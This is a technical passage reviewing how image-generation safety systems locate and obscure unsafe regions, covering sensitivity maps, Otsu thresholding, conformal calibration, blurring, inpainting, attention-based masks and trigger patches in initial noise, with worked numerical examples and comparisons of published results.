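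The nominal strength of the noise can also be misleading. Butkus and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05, but then clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Because they had already shifted these values so that the average colour was 0, the clipping turned everything darker than average into the average colour. They point out that their test therefore acted mostly as partial occlusion. Looking at a few decoded pictures is a simple way to check whether a chosen $\beta$ hides anything.

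### Clipping and the number of draws

With strong noise, each patch has a genuine average drop $\mu$, and individual draws vary around it with some standard deviation $\sigma$. The upward bias from clipping each draw before averaging depends on both. If the draws follow a normal distribution, the expected clipped drop is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,d)\big] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

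where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. With an invented $\sigma$ of 0.01 and ten draws per patch, the two orders of calculation give these expected values:

| True average drop | Clip each draw, then average | Average ten draws, then clip |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.0000 |
| 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0100 |
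| 0.02 | 0.0201 | 0.0200 |

Clipping first gives a harmless patch a score of 0.0040, regardless of the number of draws. Averaging first reduces this to 0.0013 after ten draws, and the error continues to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The order hardly affects patches with large drops, so clipping first mainly raises the background and reduces the contrast. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the classifier's output over all samples before comparing it with the original, and then keeping the sign of the difference.

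The number of draws should depend on the smallest difference between patches that matters. Let $\delta$ be that difference. The difference between two patch averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$, and requiring $\delta$ to be at least twice as large gives

$$m \ge 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Eight draws are enough if $\delta$ equals $\sigma$, but 32 are necessary if $\delta$ is half as large. Zintgraf and colleagues used similar numbers, with 20 samples per patch in the 2016 version of their paper and 10 in the 2017 version. However, their replacement patches followed the colours of the surrounding pixels, and the effect of latent noise may vary more. For latent noise, $\sigma$ has no published value, but a program can estimate it from repeated draws in a few patches.

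Finer grids need more draws per patch as well as more patches. If a patch's four quarters contribute equally and independently, each has a quarter of the drop but half of the standard deviation. The ratio $\sigma/\delta$ then doubles, and the required number of draws quadruples. Since there are also four times as many patches, doubling $N$ at the same reliability takes 16 times as many decodings. Eight draws with $N = 8$ take 512 decodings, while the 32 draws needed with $N = 16$ take 8,192.

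The program can use more draws in some patches than in others. With $N = 8$, it could start with one opposite pair for each of the 64 patches, which takes 128 decodings. Most patches will probably be clearly high or clearly low, so it could then use another seven pairs for each of the ten most doubtful ones. That would add 140 decodings, for a total of 268, compared with 1,024 for sixteen draws in every patch.

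## Turning the map into a mask and an edited image

A sensitivity map gives every patch a number, but editing the image requires a yes-or-no decision for each patch. Disciplined Diffusion computes a threshold from the map's values, marks the patches above it, and blurs those parts of the provisional image.

### Otsu's threshold

The threshold comes from a method that Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979 for separating objects from the background in grey-scale pictures. The method tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that best separates the values into a low group and a high group.

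The program first sorts the map's values into $L$ levels, like the bars of a histogram. Let $q_k$ be the share of values at level $k$. A threshold $t$ divides them into two groups with shares

$$a_0(t) = \sum_{k \le t} q_k, \qquad a_1(t) = \sum_{k > t} q_k$$

and means

$$\mu_0(t) = \sum_{k \le t} \frac{q_k}{a_0(t)}\,k, \qquad \mu_1(t) = \sum_{k > t} \frac{q_k}{a_1(t)}\,k$$

The method chooses the threshold with the largest between-class variance:

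$$t^\star = \arg\max_t\, \sigma_b^2(t), \qquad \sigma_b^2(t) = a_0(t)\,a_1(t)\,\big(\mu_0(t)-\mu_1(t)\big)^2$$

The squared factor is large when the means lie far apart, and the product $a_0 a_1$ is small when one group is nearly empty. *A C++ Implementation of Otsu's Image Segmentation Method* (Balarini and Nesmachnow, 2016) explains that maximising this quantity also makes each group as compact as possible, because the variance between the groups and the variance within them add up to a fixed total.

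The invented 4 × 4 map has seven drops of 0, five of 0.01, and one each of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. That allows five different splits:

| Patches in the high group | Mean of low group | Mean of high group | Between-class variance (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (0.01 and above) | 0 | 0.034 | 2.9 |
| 4 (0.05 and above) | 0.004 | 0.065 | 6.9 |
| 3 (0.06 and above) | 0.008 | 0.070 | 5.9 |
| 2 (0.07 and above) | 0.011 | 0.075 | 4.4 |
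| 1 (0.08) | 0.015 | 0.080 | 2.5 |

The second split wins, so the mask covers the four central patches.

The paper's formulas, taken literally, may not give this mask. They put level $t^\star$ in the low group, but Zhang and colleagues mark every value greater than or equal to $t^\star$. All thresholds in the gap between 0.01 and 0.05 split the values the same way. If the program keeps the lowest of these, $t^\star$ is the level that contains 0.01, and the mask grows to nine patches, more than half of the image. Balarini and Nesmachnow's pseudocode also keeps the lowest threshold but avoids this problem by marking only values strictly above it.

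The paper also doesn't explain how the $N \times N$ map becomes a mask over pixels. Repeating each value across its square of pixels leaves the histogram unchanged. Smooth interpolation would add intermediate values, which could move the threshold.

### Where the threshold goes wrong

Otsu's method compares the values in a map only with each other. If every drop in the example were ten times smaller, every between-class variance would be a hundred times smaller, and the method would still choose the same split. The program would then blur the central quarter of the picture because of drops of 0.005 to 0.008, which could easily be chance. This matters because the safety score is based only on the prompt, so harmless images can reach this stage.

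The program might blur part of a harmless image. In a simple model, the differences for all patches follow a normal distribution around 0 before clipping. With many patches, the best threshold is then about 0.7 standard deviations above 0, and the mask covers about 24 per cent of the image.

The program could check whether the split is meaningful. Along with the threshold, Octave's *otsuthresh* function returns a separability score between 0 and 1, which is the between-class variance divided by the total variance. The score is 0.93 for the invented map and about 0.74 for the map of pure noise. These scores are close, and with only 16 values, pure noise could score higher by chance. The score also ignores the size of the drops. Requiring a minimum drop well above the variation between noise draws would be a better safeguard.

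A map with the same value everywhere has no best threshold. If the map contains only zeros and the program falls back on a threshold of 0, blurring every pixel whose value is greater than or equal to the threshold blurs the whole image, while blurring only pixels above the threshold leaves the image unchanged.

The method also has few values to split, 16 when $N = 4$ and 64 when $N = 8$, so a single patch can determine the result. If the largest drop in the example were 0.20 instead of 0.08, the best split would put that patch in a group of its own. The other three central patches would stay sharp, even though their drops are unchanged. A latent position that affects the whole decoded image could produce an outlier like this.

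Large unsafe areas cause a different error. Suppose a nude figure covers 12 of 16 patches, six with a drop of 0.07 and six with 0.03, and the four background patches have a drop of 0. Separating the figure from the background gives a between-class variance of 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, but separating the stronger half of the figure from everything else gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁴. The program therefore blurs only half of the figure. Balarini and Nesmachnow note that the method needs a histogram with two peaks and can't separate three classes with one threshold. It also ignores where the values are in the image, so it can't use the fact that the figure is one connected object.

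### Fixed and calibrated thresholds

A fixed minimum drop, such as 0.03, would select the same four patches in the example and would select none if all the drops were ten times smaller. But the right minimum depends on the patch size, the noise strength and the version of CLIP. In Disciplined Diffusion it may also depend on the prompt, because each prompt gets its own reference embedding.

Some systems fix the size of the mask instead. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained detector to draw a risk map and marks the top 15 per cent of its pixels. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) adds up pixel importances within square cells and marks the highest cells until they cover a chosen share of the image. With a 5 per cent share and cells 16 pixels wide, this marked a squirrel's head, while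 thresholding individual pixels gave a scattered region. A fixed share makes the mask's size predictable, but that size is wrong whenever the unsafe area is larger or smaller. In the 4 × 4 example, 15 per cent is 2.4 patches, so the mask would miss at least one of the central four.

With labelled examples, an operator can choose the threshold according to how much unsafe content the mask may miss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) does this for medical images. Let $Y_i$ be the truly unsafe area in labelled image $i$, and let $C_i(\tau)$ be the mask at threshold $\tau$. For $n$ labelled images and a tolerated average miss of $\alpha$, the threshold is

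$$\tau' = \max\left\{\tau : \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{|C_i(\tau)\cap Y_i|}{|Y_i|}\right) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

The fraction inside the sum is the share of the unsafe area that the mask covers. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) states the rule in this form but prints a minimum instead of a maximum, which would choose the lowest threshold and mask everything. The extra $1/(n+1)$ allows for the limited sample, so a guarantee of 1 per cent needs at least 99 labelled images.

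*Conformal Risk Control* tested the rule on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so a rate of 10 per cent could mean that one image in ten remains completely exposed. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the labelled ones, which is doubtful when users are searching for prompts that get past the filter. Calibration can't improve a bad map. If the map highlights the wrong places, meeting the target requires masking nearly everything.

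Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, calibrate against false positives by shrinking a mask until it contains few wrongly marked pixels. For redaction, a missed area usually does more harm than an unnecessary blur, so calibrating against missed pixels is more suitable. No one seems to have applied either kind of calibration to a noise-based sensitivity map.

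### Blurring the masked area

Once it has the mask, Disciplined Diffusion blurs a copy of the whole provisional image and uses the copy wherever the mask is 1:

$$x(u,v,c) = \big(1-\mathbf{1}_{\text{loc}}(u,v)\big)\,x^{(0)}(u,v,c) + \mathbf{1}_{\text{loc}}(u,v)\,\big(G * x^{(0)}\big)(u,v,c)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ give the pixel's position, $c$ is its colour channel, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{loc}}$ is the mask. $G * x^{(0)}$ is the image after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. Pixels outside the mask do not change.

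The paper doesn't give $\sigma$, the width of the blur, which determines how much remains visible. A Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$. With $\sigma = 5$, a pattern with a period of 64 pixels keeps 89 per cent of its contrast. With $\sigma = 20$, the same pattern keeps 15 per cent, but one with a period of 160 pixels keeps 73 per cent. The outline of a large figure can therefore remain visible after a blur that removes its fine detail.

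Blurring may also do little to change how people judge a picture. Park and colleagues asked 178 people to rate the immorality of images from 1 to 5, using an original and four edited versions for each of ten prompts. Repainting the marked region with an inpainting model lowered the ratings most. Both methods that changed the image through new text also lowered them significantly, but blurring did not. Ten prompts are a small sample, and a blurred gun may disturb people in a different way from a blurred nude, but the result is a reason to consider regeneration.

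### Regenerating the masked area

GuardPaint regenerates unsafe regions during image generation. Its detector checks the last two denoising steps. If it finds nudity or violence, a version of Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, retrained to produce safe content, generates five candidates for the marked region. The detector scores each one. A candidate qualifies only if it raises the safety score by more than 0.01 and passes minimum scores for image quality and fidelity to the prompt. GuardPaint then puts the best qualifying candidate back into the latent.

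If no candidate qualifies, GuardPaint keeps the unedited image, which preserves image quality but leaves the unsafe content in place. A fallback to blurring or a black square would be safer. Dhoot and colleagues also report that the masks can miss the unsafe region or cover too much, especially in highly stylised art and crowded scenes. A repair adds 7 to 8 seconds per checked step for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and about 20 seconds for FLUX, on an A6000 graphics card.

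Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeCtrl* that replacing one concept with another can leave something that doesn't fit the scene. Their system suppresses the unsafe content in a detected region during generation without specifying what should replace it.

### Published examples that show no blurring

The sample images in the Disciplined Diffusion paper look regenerated, with restructured scenes and newly clothed figures. In discussing them, the paper states that the system "does not produce blank, blurred, or blocked outputs", which contradicts the Gaussian blur in its method section.

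This leaves it unclear which edit the experiments measured. If the system blurred the images, the reported removal rates apply to blurring, and the samples were made with a different edit. If it regenerated them, the paper omits the step mainly responsible for the removal, and the new images might have been safe even with a badly placed mask.

The paper doesn't say whether the heat maps beside the samples are sensitivity maps or the output of another detector. The maps use a confidence scale from 0 to 1, whereas the drops in CLIP similarity would be a few hundredths unless someone rescaled them.

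The choice of edit also affects how easily a persistent user can tell that the filter intervened. A plausible new picture might hide the intervention, but a blurred square reveals it almost as clearly as a black image does.

### Obscuring regions until the verdict changes

A one-off threshold never tests whether the edit worked. An earlier method checks after every step. Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024), in *Image Safeguarding*, wanted to hide the unsafe parts of social media images while leaving the rest visible to moderators and investigators. The method works as follows:

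1. A classifier judges the image unsafe.
2. A segmentation method divides the image into regions that follow its colours and shapes.
3. An attribution method uses the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the verdict. The program averages these values within each region and ranks the regions.
4. The program obscures the top region and runs the classifier again. If the verdict is still "unsafe", it obscures the top two regions, then the top three, and so on.
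5. It stops when another class scores above 0.5, or gives up after ten regions.

Testing every combination of 25 regions would take more than 33 million classifier passes, while this search takes at most ten.

Bethany and colleagues tested five attribution methods on 585 images and found little difference between them. For sexually explicit images, each method changed the verdict in 90.6 per cent of cases. The methods differed most on cyberbullying images, where FullGrad changed the verdict in 82.0 per cent of cases and the other four each did so in 79.5 per cent.

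The choice of segmentation method mattered far more. With FullGrad throughout, the success rates in per cent were:

| Segmentation method | Sexually explicit | Cyberbullying | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASS | 90.6 | 82.0 | 72.8 |
| SLIC | 76.6 | 60.0 | 33.4 |
| Compact Watershed | 51.2 | 50.0 | 33.1 |
| SAM | 29.5 | 50.0 | 39.5 |
| Felzenszwalb | 19.9 | 20.5 | 38.4 |

BASS adapts the number and shape of its regions to the image. Part of its advantage may come from the limit of ten regions, which penalises methods that produce small ones. On sexually explicit images, Felzenszwalb's method obscured only 12.2 per cent of the picture on average, compared with 35.0 per cent for BASS. Still, the results suggest that square patches are a poor shape for the final mask. A program could instead average the sensitivity map within regions that follow the picture's outlines, then threshold those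 averages.

The best combination succeeded in 81.8 per cent of cases across the three categories, but it obscured 40.1 per cent of the image on average, which is a lot for a method meant to hide as little as possible. Success meant only that the classifier's label changed. Images with large obscured areas are unlike those the classifier was trained on, and this may sometimes have caused the change.

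Checking after each edit would fix several weaknesses of Otsu's threshold. The program would not edit an image that already scores as safe. If two nude figures each keep the score high, it would continue after hiding the first. If it runs out of attempts with the score still high, it can withhold the image. With blurring, each check takes one more CLIP pass and no decoding.

But stopping as soon as the score is low enough can leave unsafe content visible. Suppose the program in the 4 × 4 example stops once the similarity falls below 0.24, and that blurring a patch lowers the similarity as much as noise did. Blurring the top patch alone lowers it from 0.30 to 0.22, so the program stops with three of the four central patches still sharp. It would be safer to blur everything in the initial mask first and use the score only to decide whether to blur more. A different detector should also do the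 final check, because CLIP may fail to detect the same content in the edited image that it missed when making the map.

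## Locating unsafe regions by gradients, attention and initial noise

A noise-based map uses only the outputs of the decoder and CLIP, but it requires a separate decoding for every patch. A program that can read a network's internal values can find unsafe regions with less computation, either by computing gradients or by reading the generator's attention layers while the image is still forming. Even before generation starts, the initial noise gives some indication of where an object will appear.

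### Gradients

The simplest gradient method would work on the finished latent and use the same CLIP score as a noise-based map. One forward and one backward pass through the decoder and CLIP give the rate at which the similarity changes with each number in the latent. A clipped map made with weak noise only estimates the length of this gradient in each patch, so one backward pass could replace many decodings. But the length still has no sign, and a gradient can't predict the effect of noise strong enough to hide the content completely.

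ASCG, the system by Kil and colleagues that steers generation away from nudity, computes gradients during denoising instead. Its classifier for noisy latents distinguishes four classes, with 1,500 generated training images each:

- pictures generated from ImageNet class names
- people in ordinary clothes
- nude people
- clothed people with artificial colour damage.

Kil and colleagues added the last class because strong steering can spoil an image's colours. Some of this damage is bright noise in random patches, so the classifier learns to tell corrupted patches from nudity. CLIP had no such training, although a noise-based map depends on how CLIP responds to corrupted patches.

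Grad-CAM then locates the evidence for nudity. It takes the activations $A_k$ of an intermediate layer of the classifier, where $k$ numbers the channels. For each channel, it averages the gradient of the nudity score $y$ over all $n$ positions, and uses the result as a weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad s(i,j) = \max\Big\{0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j)\Big\}$$

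Suppose the layer has two channels with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A position with activations 2 and 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A position with activations 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes 0. The layer's grid is coarser than the latent's, so ASCG enlarges the map by interpolation.

ASCG steers only when the average of the map is above the 10th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the training set. It then pushes the latent towards the safe class and away from the harmful one, more strongly inside the mask than outside. The mask threshold falls as denoising proceeds. On any given map, a lower threshold marks more positions, although Kil and colleagues write that lowering it makes the intervention more localised.

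They tested the two restrictions separately on three sets of adversarial prompts. An image counts as a success if the vision-language model Qwen3-VL rates it safe or only partly explicit. (They distrust the detector NudeNet, which flags about as many of ASCG's Ring-A-Bell images as of the undefended model's.)

| Steering | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 0.556 | 0.228 |
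| Whole image, every step | 0.646 | 0.866 | 0.531 |
| Whole image, selected steps | 0.671 | 0.845 | 0.525 |
| By region, every step | 0.747 | 0.852 | 0.555 |
| By region, selected steps | 0.835 | 0.887 | 0.590 |

On Ring-A-Bell, steering everywhere had a success rate of 0.646. Steering by region raised it to 0.747, and selecting the steps as well raised it to 0.835. The total gain was 0.189, compared with 0.021 on UnlearnDiff and 0.059 on MMA-Diffusion. The Ring-A-Bell set seems to be small, however. The reported fractions fit a total of 79 images, in which case the rise from 0.747 to 0.835 amounts to seven images. On MMA-Diffusion, the share of fully safe images fell from 0.175 to 0.162, so the whole gain came from partly explicit images.

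The benefit of selecting steps is hard to explain. Adding the cut-off to regional steering reduced the share of fully explicit Ring-A-Bell images from 0.215 to 0.089. But if latents during generation resembled the training set, about 90 per cent would pass the cut-off, and ASCG would skip few steps.

The benefit of regional steering is only indirect evidence that the mask is in the right place, because the strength of the steering changes along with its location. A comparison with a randomly placed mask of the same size would separate the two effects. Kil and colleagues show example maps but report no measure of how well the maps match the exposed areas.

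### Attention in U-Net models

In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, each position in the layer's grid has a query vector, each word has a key vector, and their dot product determines how much the word influences that position. The dot products for one word therefore form a map of its influence across the image. The word doesn't have to be in the prompt, because a program can compare any key with the queries the U-Net has already computed.

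In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tried using the attention map for the words "nude person". The map spilled into the background and highlighted a cat, probably because cats wear no clothes. They then replaced the words' embedding with one learned from eight generated images, five unsafe and three safe, some of them with cats and dogs. For the unsafe images, they used Grounded-SAM, a segmentation model that finds objects from text labels, to make masks that covered exposed skin but left out hair and faces. The safe images got empty masks. They stored the U-Net's internal values at all 50 denoising steps and adjusted only the embedding until its attention maps matched the masks.

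The maps come from layers with grids of 16 × 16 and 32 × 32, since the 64 × 64 layers were too noisy. On a 512-pixel image, each cell of the 32 × 32 grid covers 16 × 16 pixels. A noise-based map would need $N = 32$ to match this resolution, which is probably too fine for it to work.

During generation, Detect-and-Guide treats values above 0.5 as unsafe and edits every area with a value of 0.01 or more. If the area to edit covers at least 80 per cent of the image, it leaves the latent unchanged, on the assumption that no object has formed yet. In training, it rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. If it does the same during generation, every map contains a value of 1, even for a harmless picture. Otsu's threshold has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues report that a bare wall produces only a few values above 0.5, which would limit the problem.

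Adding these maps to two existing steering methods removed more nudity while changing harmless pictures less. With SEGA, the share of exposed body parts removed rose from 86 to 92 per cent, and the FID between defended and undefended pictures on harmless prompts fell from 33.5 to 23.7. With the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion, the removal rate rose from 81 to 98 per cent and the FID fell from 41.1 to 28.0. One would expect these gains from a mask in roughly the right place, but the system also adjusts the strength of the steering. Without stronger steering where the map's values are high, only 54 per cent of the nudity was removed. Li and colleagues don't report how much their masks overlap with the exposed areas.

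SafeCtrl reports an overlap score, though not for unsafe images. Zhang and colleagues trained a small attention block, with its own learned tokens for unsafe concepts, to run alongside the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The block multiplies a cross-attention map by a self-attention map, which adds information about how parts of the image relate to each other. It also smooths the mask across steps, giving the previous step's smoothed mask 30 per cent of the weight. Training requires ten images with correct masks per concept.

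SafeCtrl tested the block on cars, faces and horses because no large set of unsafe images has pixel-level labels. The metric was intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct masks divided by the total area they cover together. Two masks of equal size that overlap by half score 33 per cent.

| | Cars | Faces | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCtrl | 72.1 | 78.3 | 65.7 |
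| Concept Replacer, an earlier safety method | 69.3 | 78.1 | 64.3 |

These scores are respectable for ten training images, but they may not carry over to nudity, because cars and horses have clearer outlines than exposed skin, which continues under the edge of a sleeve or a sheet.

Another experiment compared SafeCtrl's masked suppression with the same suppression applied to the whole image. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet counted 586 detections for the undefended model, 55 with the mask and 48 without it. The mask apparently covers most, but not all, of the unsafe content. Using it also kept the images much closer to those of the undefended model, with an FID of 12.1 instead of 20.7.

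### Visual patches in diffusion transformers

Newer generators such as FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer. The transformer divides the image into small squares, represents each as a vector called a token, and lets image and text tokens attend to each other in the same layers. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) locates unsafe content in these models by comparing image tokens with examples of unsafe content instead of with words.

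To collect the examples, they generate unsafe images, let Grounded-SAM mark the unclothed body parts, and store the attention layer's output vectors for those places at the last denoising step. Two images yield 29 such vectors, which they call anchors. During a later generation, each image token $O_t(h,w)$ gets the score

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{O_t(h,w)\cdot o_k}{\sqrt{D}} = \frac{O_t(h,w)\cdot \bar{o}}{\sqrt{D}}$$

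where $o_1, \dots, o_m$ are the anchors, $\bar{o}$ is their average and $D$ is the length of the vectors. The system marks tokens above a threshold, which is 0.6 for nudity. It then keeps only the connected regions with the highest scores, which removes isolated false alarms.

The right-hand side of the formula isn't in the paper, but it follows from the left. It shows that the method compares every token with a single average vector, however many anchors there are. This may explain why the share of harmful images fell only from 9.4 per cent with anchors from one image to 8.9 per cent with anchors from eight. Rare kinds of unsafe content could also disappear in the average. Comparing each token with its closest anchor instead would avoid this, but would probably cause more false alarms.

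Yang and colleagues compared their method with attention to text tokens for four concepts. The first number in each cell is the accuracy and the second is the false-positive rate, both in per cent:

| Concept | Text attention | Visual patches, new images | Visual patches, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 93, 5 | 98, 6 | 98, 7 |
| Pikachu | 97, 1 | 99, 4 | 99, 2 |
| Weapons | 88, 18 | 88, 18 | 91, 9 |
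| Blood | 99, 0 | 99, 1 | 96, 1 |

Visual patches were five points more accurate for nudity, with slightly more false positives. For newly generated images, they had no advantage on weapons or blood.

Yang and colleagues give no formula for "localization accuracy", so it isn't clear what it measures. They measured false positives on 1,000 harmless COCO images, which suggests the figures may show how often the system detects that a concept is present, not how well the mask fits. Even if the accuracy counts individual tokens, a high score would be easy to get, because an empty mask is right for 90 per cent of the tokens when nudity covers a tenth of an image. The text-based method in the comparison was not the learned embedding from Detect-and-Guide, so the table doesn't show which of those two is better.

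On three RTX 4090 graphics cards, generating a 1024-pixel image takes 19 seconds without the defence, 21 seconds with it when the image is safe, and 25 seconds when the system has to intervene. Comparing tokens with anchors takes about 2 seconds.

Yang and colleagues also studied when unsafe content enters the image. In text-to-image generation, attention from text to image dominates only during the first three of 28 steps. After that, the image tokens mostly attend to each other and refine the existing content. When the model edits an existing picture, that picture continues to influence the result for most of the run.

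A system that steers generation has to act early, but an early map may be unreliable. Li and colleagues found that some nudity, which they attribute to memorised training images, takes shape within the first five steps and is hard to remove after that. SafeCtrl's overlap scores were low in the first, noisiest steps and stabilised only in roughly the last fifth. Yang and colleagues report precise maps from the first few steps, but they show this with pictures instead of overlap scores, and on a different model. A program that only blurs the finished image doesn't face this problem. It could run Grounded-SAM, which two of these systems use to make their training masks, directly on that image. Yang and colleagues caution that Grounded-SAM is less reliable for abstract concepts, but for exposed skin it would be an obvious competitor to a noise-based map.

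### Trigger patches in the initial noise

Some regions of the initial noise attract objects. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these regions trigger patches in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*. They drew 20,000 initial noises and generated 25 images from each, using five prompts for each of five objects: a stop sign, a bear, a sports ball, a handbag and an apple. An ordinary object detector then located the object in each image.

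If the object appears in the same place whatever the prompt, the noise probably determines that place. Ban and colleagues measure this with the variance of the objects' centres, which they call trigger entropy:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x_c) + \mathrm{Var}(y_c)\right)$$

Here $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the coordinates of the centre of each detected box. For the five sports-ball prompts, nearly 10 per cent of the noises had a value close to 0, which means that with these noises the ball was in almost the same place in all five images.

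One experiment tested whether the patch itself was responsible for an object's position by copying patches with the lowest trigger entropy into other noises. An object then filled more than 75 per cent of the patch's area in 44.5 per cent of cases. Fresh noise of the same mean and variance produced this result in 8.5 per cent of cases, and a random baseline reached 1 per cent. Because the experiment changed the noise directly, it is stronger causal evidence than the correlation between noise and position.

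The patches are unusual samples of noise, and artificial ones attract objects even more reliably. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1 attracted an object in 90 per cent of cases. If the program applied the noise-based procedure to the initial latent, adding independent noise of strength $\beta$ to a patch would raise its standard deviation to $\sqrt{1+\beta^2}$, which is 1.5 when $\beta$ is about 1.1. The added noise might well attract an object instead of hiding one. To avoid this, the program would have to replace the patch with fresh noise of standard deviation 1.

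Ban and colleagues also trained a detector to predict object positions from the noise alone. Its average precision for sports balls was 0.325, counting a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 50 per cent. A detector trained on shuffled labels, which could learn only where objects usually appear, scored 0.201. When the detector also had to name the object, its score fell to 0.091. The patches thus largely determine an object's position but not its identity.

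An object's position depends on the prompt as well as the initial noise. When the prompt asked for an object on the right and a strong trigger patch lay on the left, the object appeared on the right in 35.0 per cent of images and on the left in 32.5 per cent. When both favoured the right, it appeared there in 63.5 per cent. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in the later conference version, *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in Diffusion Models*, that the type of object also has some influence. Stop signs tend to appear higher in the picture and handbags lower, as they do in real photographs.

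Work on newer models supports the general idea. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 12 to 30 copies of an everyday object, then redrew only the fine detail in the initial noise (structure smaller than about an eighth of the image). Small greyscale versions of the pictures before and after this change had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.10 when all the noise was redrawn. The number of objects still changed, so the coarse part of the noise fixed the composition but not everything in it. *Seeds of Structure* also finds that the coarse components of the noise influence composition the most.

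None of these experiments involved unsafe content. Their findings probably apply to a nude figure as they do to a bear or a handbag, but an image with several people, or a close-up that fills the frame, differs greatly from the single-object images in the main study.

### Two meanings of "drive"

Saying that a region drives an image's unsafe score can mean that the unsafe content is visible there, so damaging the region in the finished latent lowers the score. It can also mean that something in that region earlier in generation caused the content to appear.

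Let $G$ be the whole denoising process, so $z_0 = G(z_T, p)$ for initial noise $z_T$ and prompt $p$, and let $F(z_0)$ be the similarity of the decoded image to the reference embedding. The noise-based method adds noise to $z_0$ and measures $F$ without running $G$. If an explicit prompt and a harmless-sounding one produced the same finished latent, their maps would be identical, given the same reference embedding and added noise. The method would also give that map for a photograph with the same latent, even though no denoising took place.

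For small changes, the chain rule shows what is missing:

$$\nabla_{z_T} F\big(G(z_T,p)\big) = J_G^\top\,\nabla_{z_0}F$$

Adding noise to the finished latent provides information only about $\nabla_{z_0}F$. The map does not use the matrix $J_G$, which describes how each number in the initial noise affects each number in the finished latent. The U-Net's attention layers let distant positions influence each other at every step, so a region of the finished latent can depend on initial noise anywhere in the grid.

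Suppose a prompt asks for a nude figure and the initial noise has a trigger patch on the left. The figure appears on the left, and adding noise to that part of the finished latent lowers the score. Replacing the trigger patch before generation might only move the figure to the right, leaving the image just as unsafe. Changing the prompt to ask for a clothed figure might remove the nudity but leave the person on the left. The map doesn't show that the initial noise determined the figure's position and the prompt determined its content.

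The division is less clear when the prompt leaves attributes unspecified. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes how models then fill them in from the initial noise. If a prompt doesn't mention clothes, the noise could therefore help determine whether the figure wears any.

Finding what causes the unsafe content requires changing the prompt or the initial noise and generating the image again. Replacing each patch of the initial noise once would take as many U-Net passes as inpainting every patch of the finished image. If the score dropped, the program would also have to check whether the unsafe content had disappeared or moved. Systems that steer during generation come closer to testing causes. When Yang and colleagues left out the noise that their system adds to marked tokens in the early steps, the share of harmful images rose from 9.3 to 39.4 per cent. They would need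 to add the same noise to unmarked tokens to show that it mattered which tokens received the noise.

Blurring a finished image requires only the first meaning, finding where the content is. But Zhang and colleagues' claim that Disciplined Diffusion acts while the image is still forming relies on the second meaning, finding how the content got there, and a heat map laid over a finished picture can't support that claim.

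### Comparison of the methods

The passes in the table are in addition to normal generation. The figures for the noise-based map are for $N = 8$ and one noise draw per patch.

| Method | Stage | Access | Training needed | Additional passes per image | Direct evidence of localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-based map | After generation | Image, encoder, decoder, CLIP | None for the noise step | 1 encoding, 64 decodings, 65 CLIP passes | No overlap score |
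| ASCG | Each denoising step | Noisy latents and noise prediction | Classifier, 6,000 images | One classifier pass forwards and one backwards per step, more when steering | Example maps |
| Detect-and-Guide | Each denoising step | U-Net's internal values | One embedding, 8 images | None for the map, one noise prediction per step for steering | Example maps |
| SafeCtrl | Each denoising step | U-Net's internal values | Attention block, 10 images per concept | One pass through a small block per step | Overlap of 66 to 78 per cent on cars, faces and horses |
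| Visual patches | Mainly the first steps | Transformer's attention outputs | None, but anchors from 2 images | None, about 2 seconds of comparisons | 98 per cent accuracy for nudity, measure undefined |
| Trigger patches | Before generation | Initial noise | Detector, 17,500 noises with 25 images each | One detector pass | Average precision of 0.33 on everyday objects |

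## How the maps are validated

Zhang and colleagues measured how much nudity remained in Disciplined Diffusion's output, which tests the prompt check, the map, the threshold and the edit together. They did not compare any map with a region that a person had marked as unsafe. As of December 2026, no later version of the paper or outside study seems to have made this comparison.

### Results for the whole system

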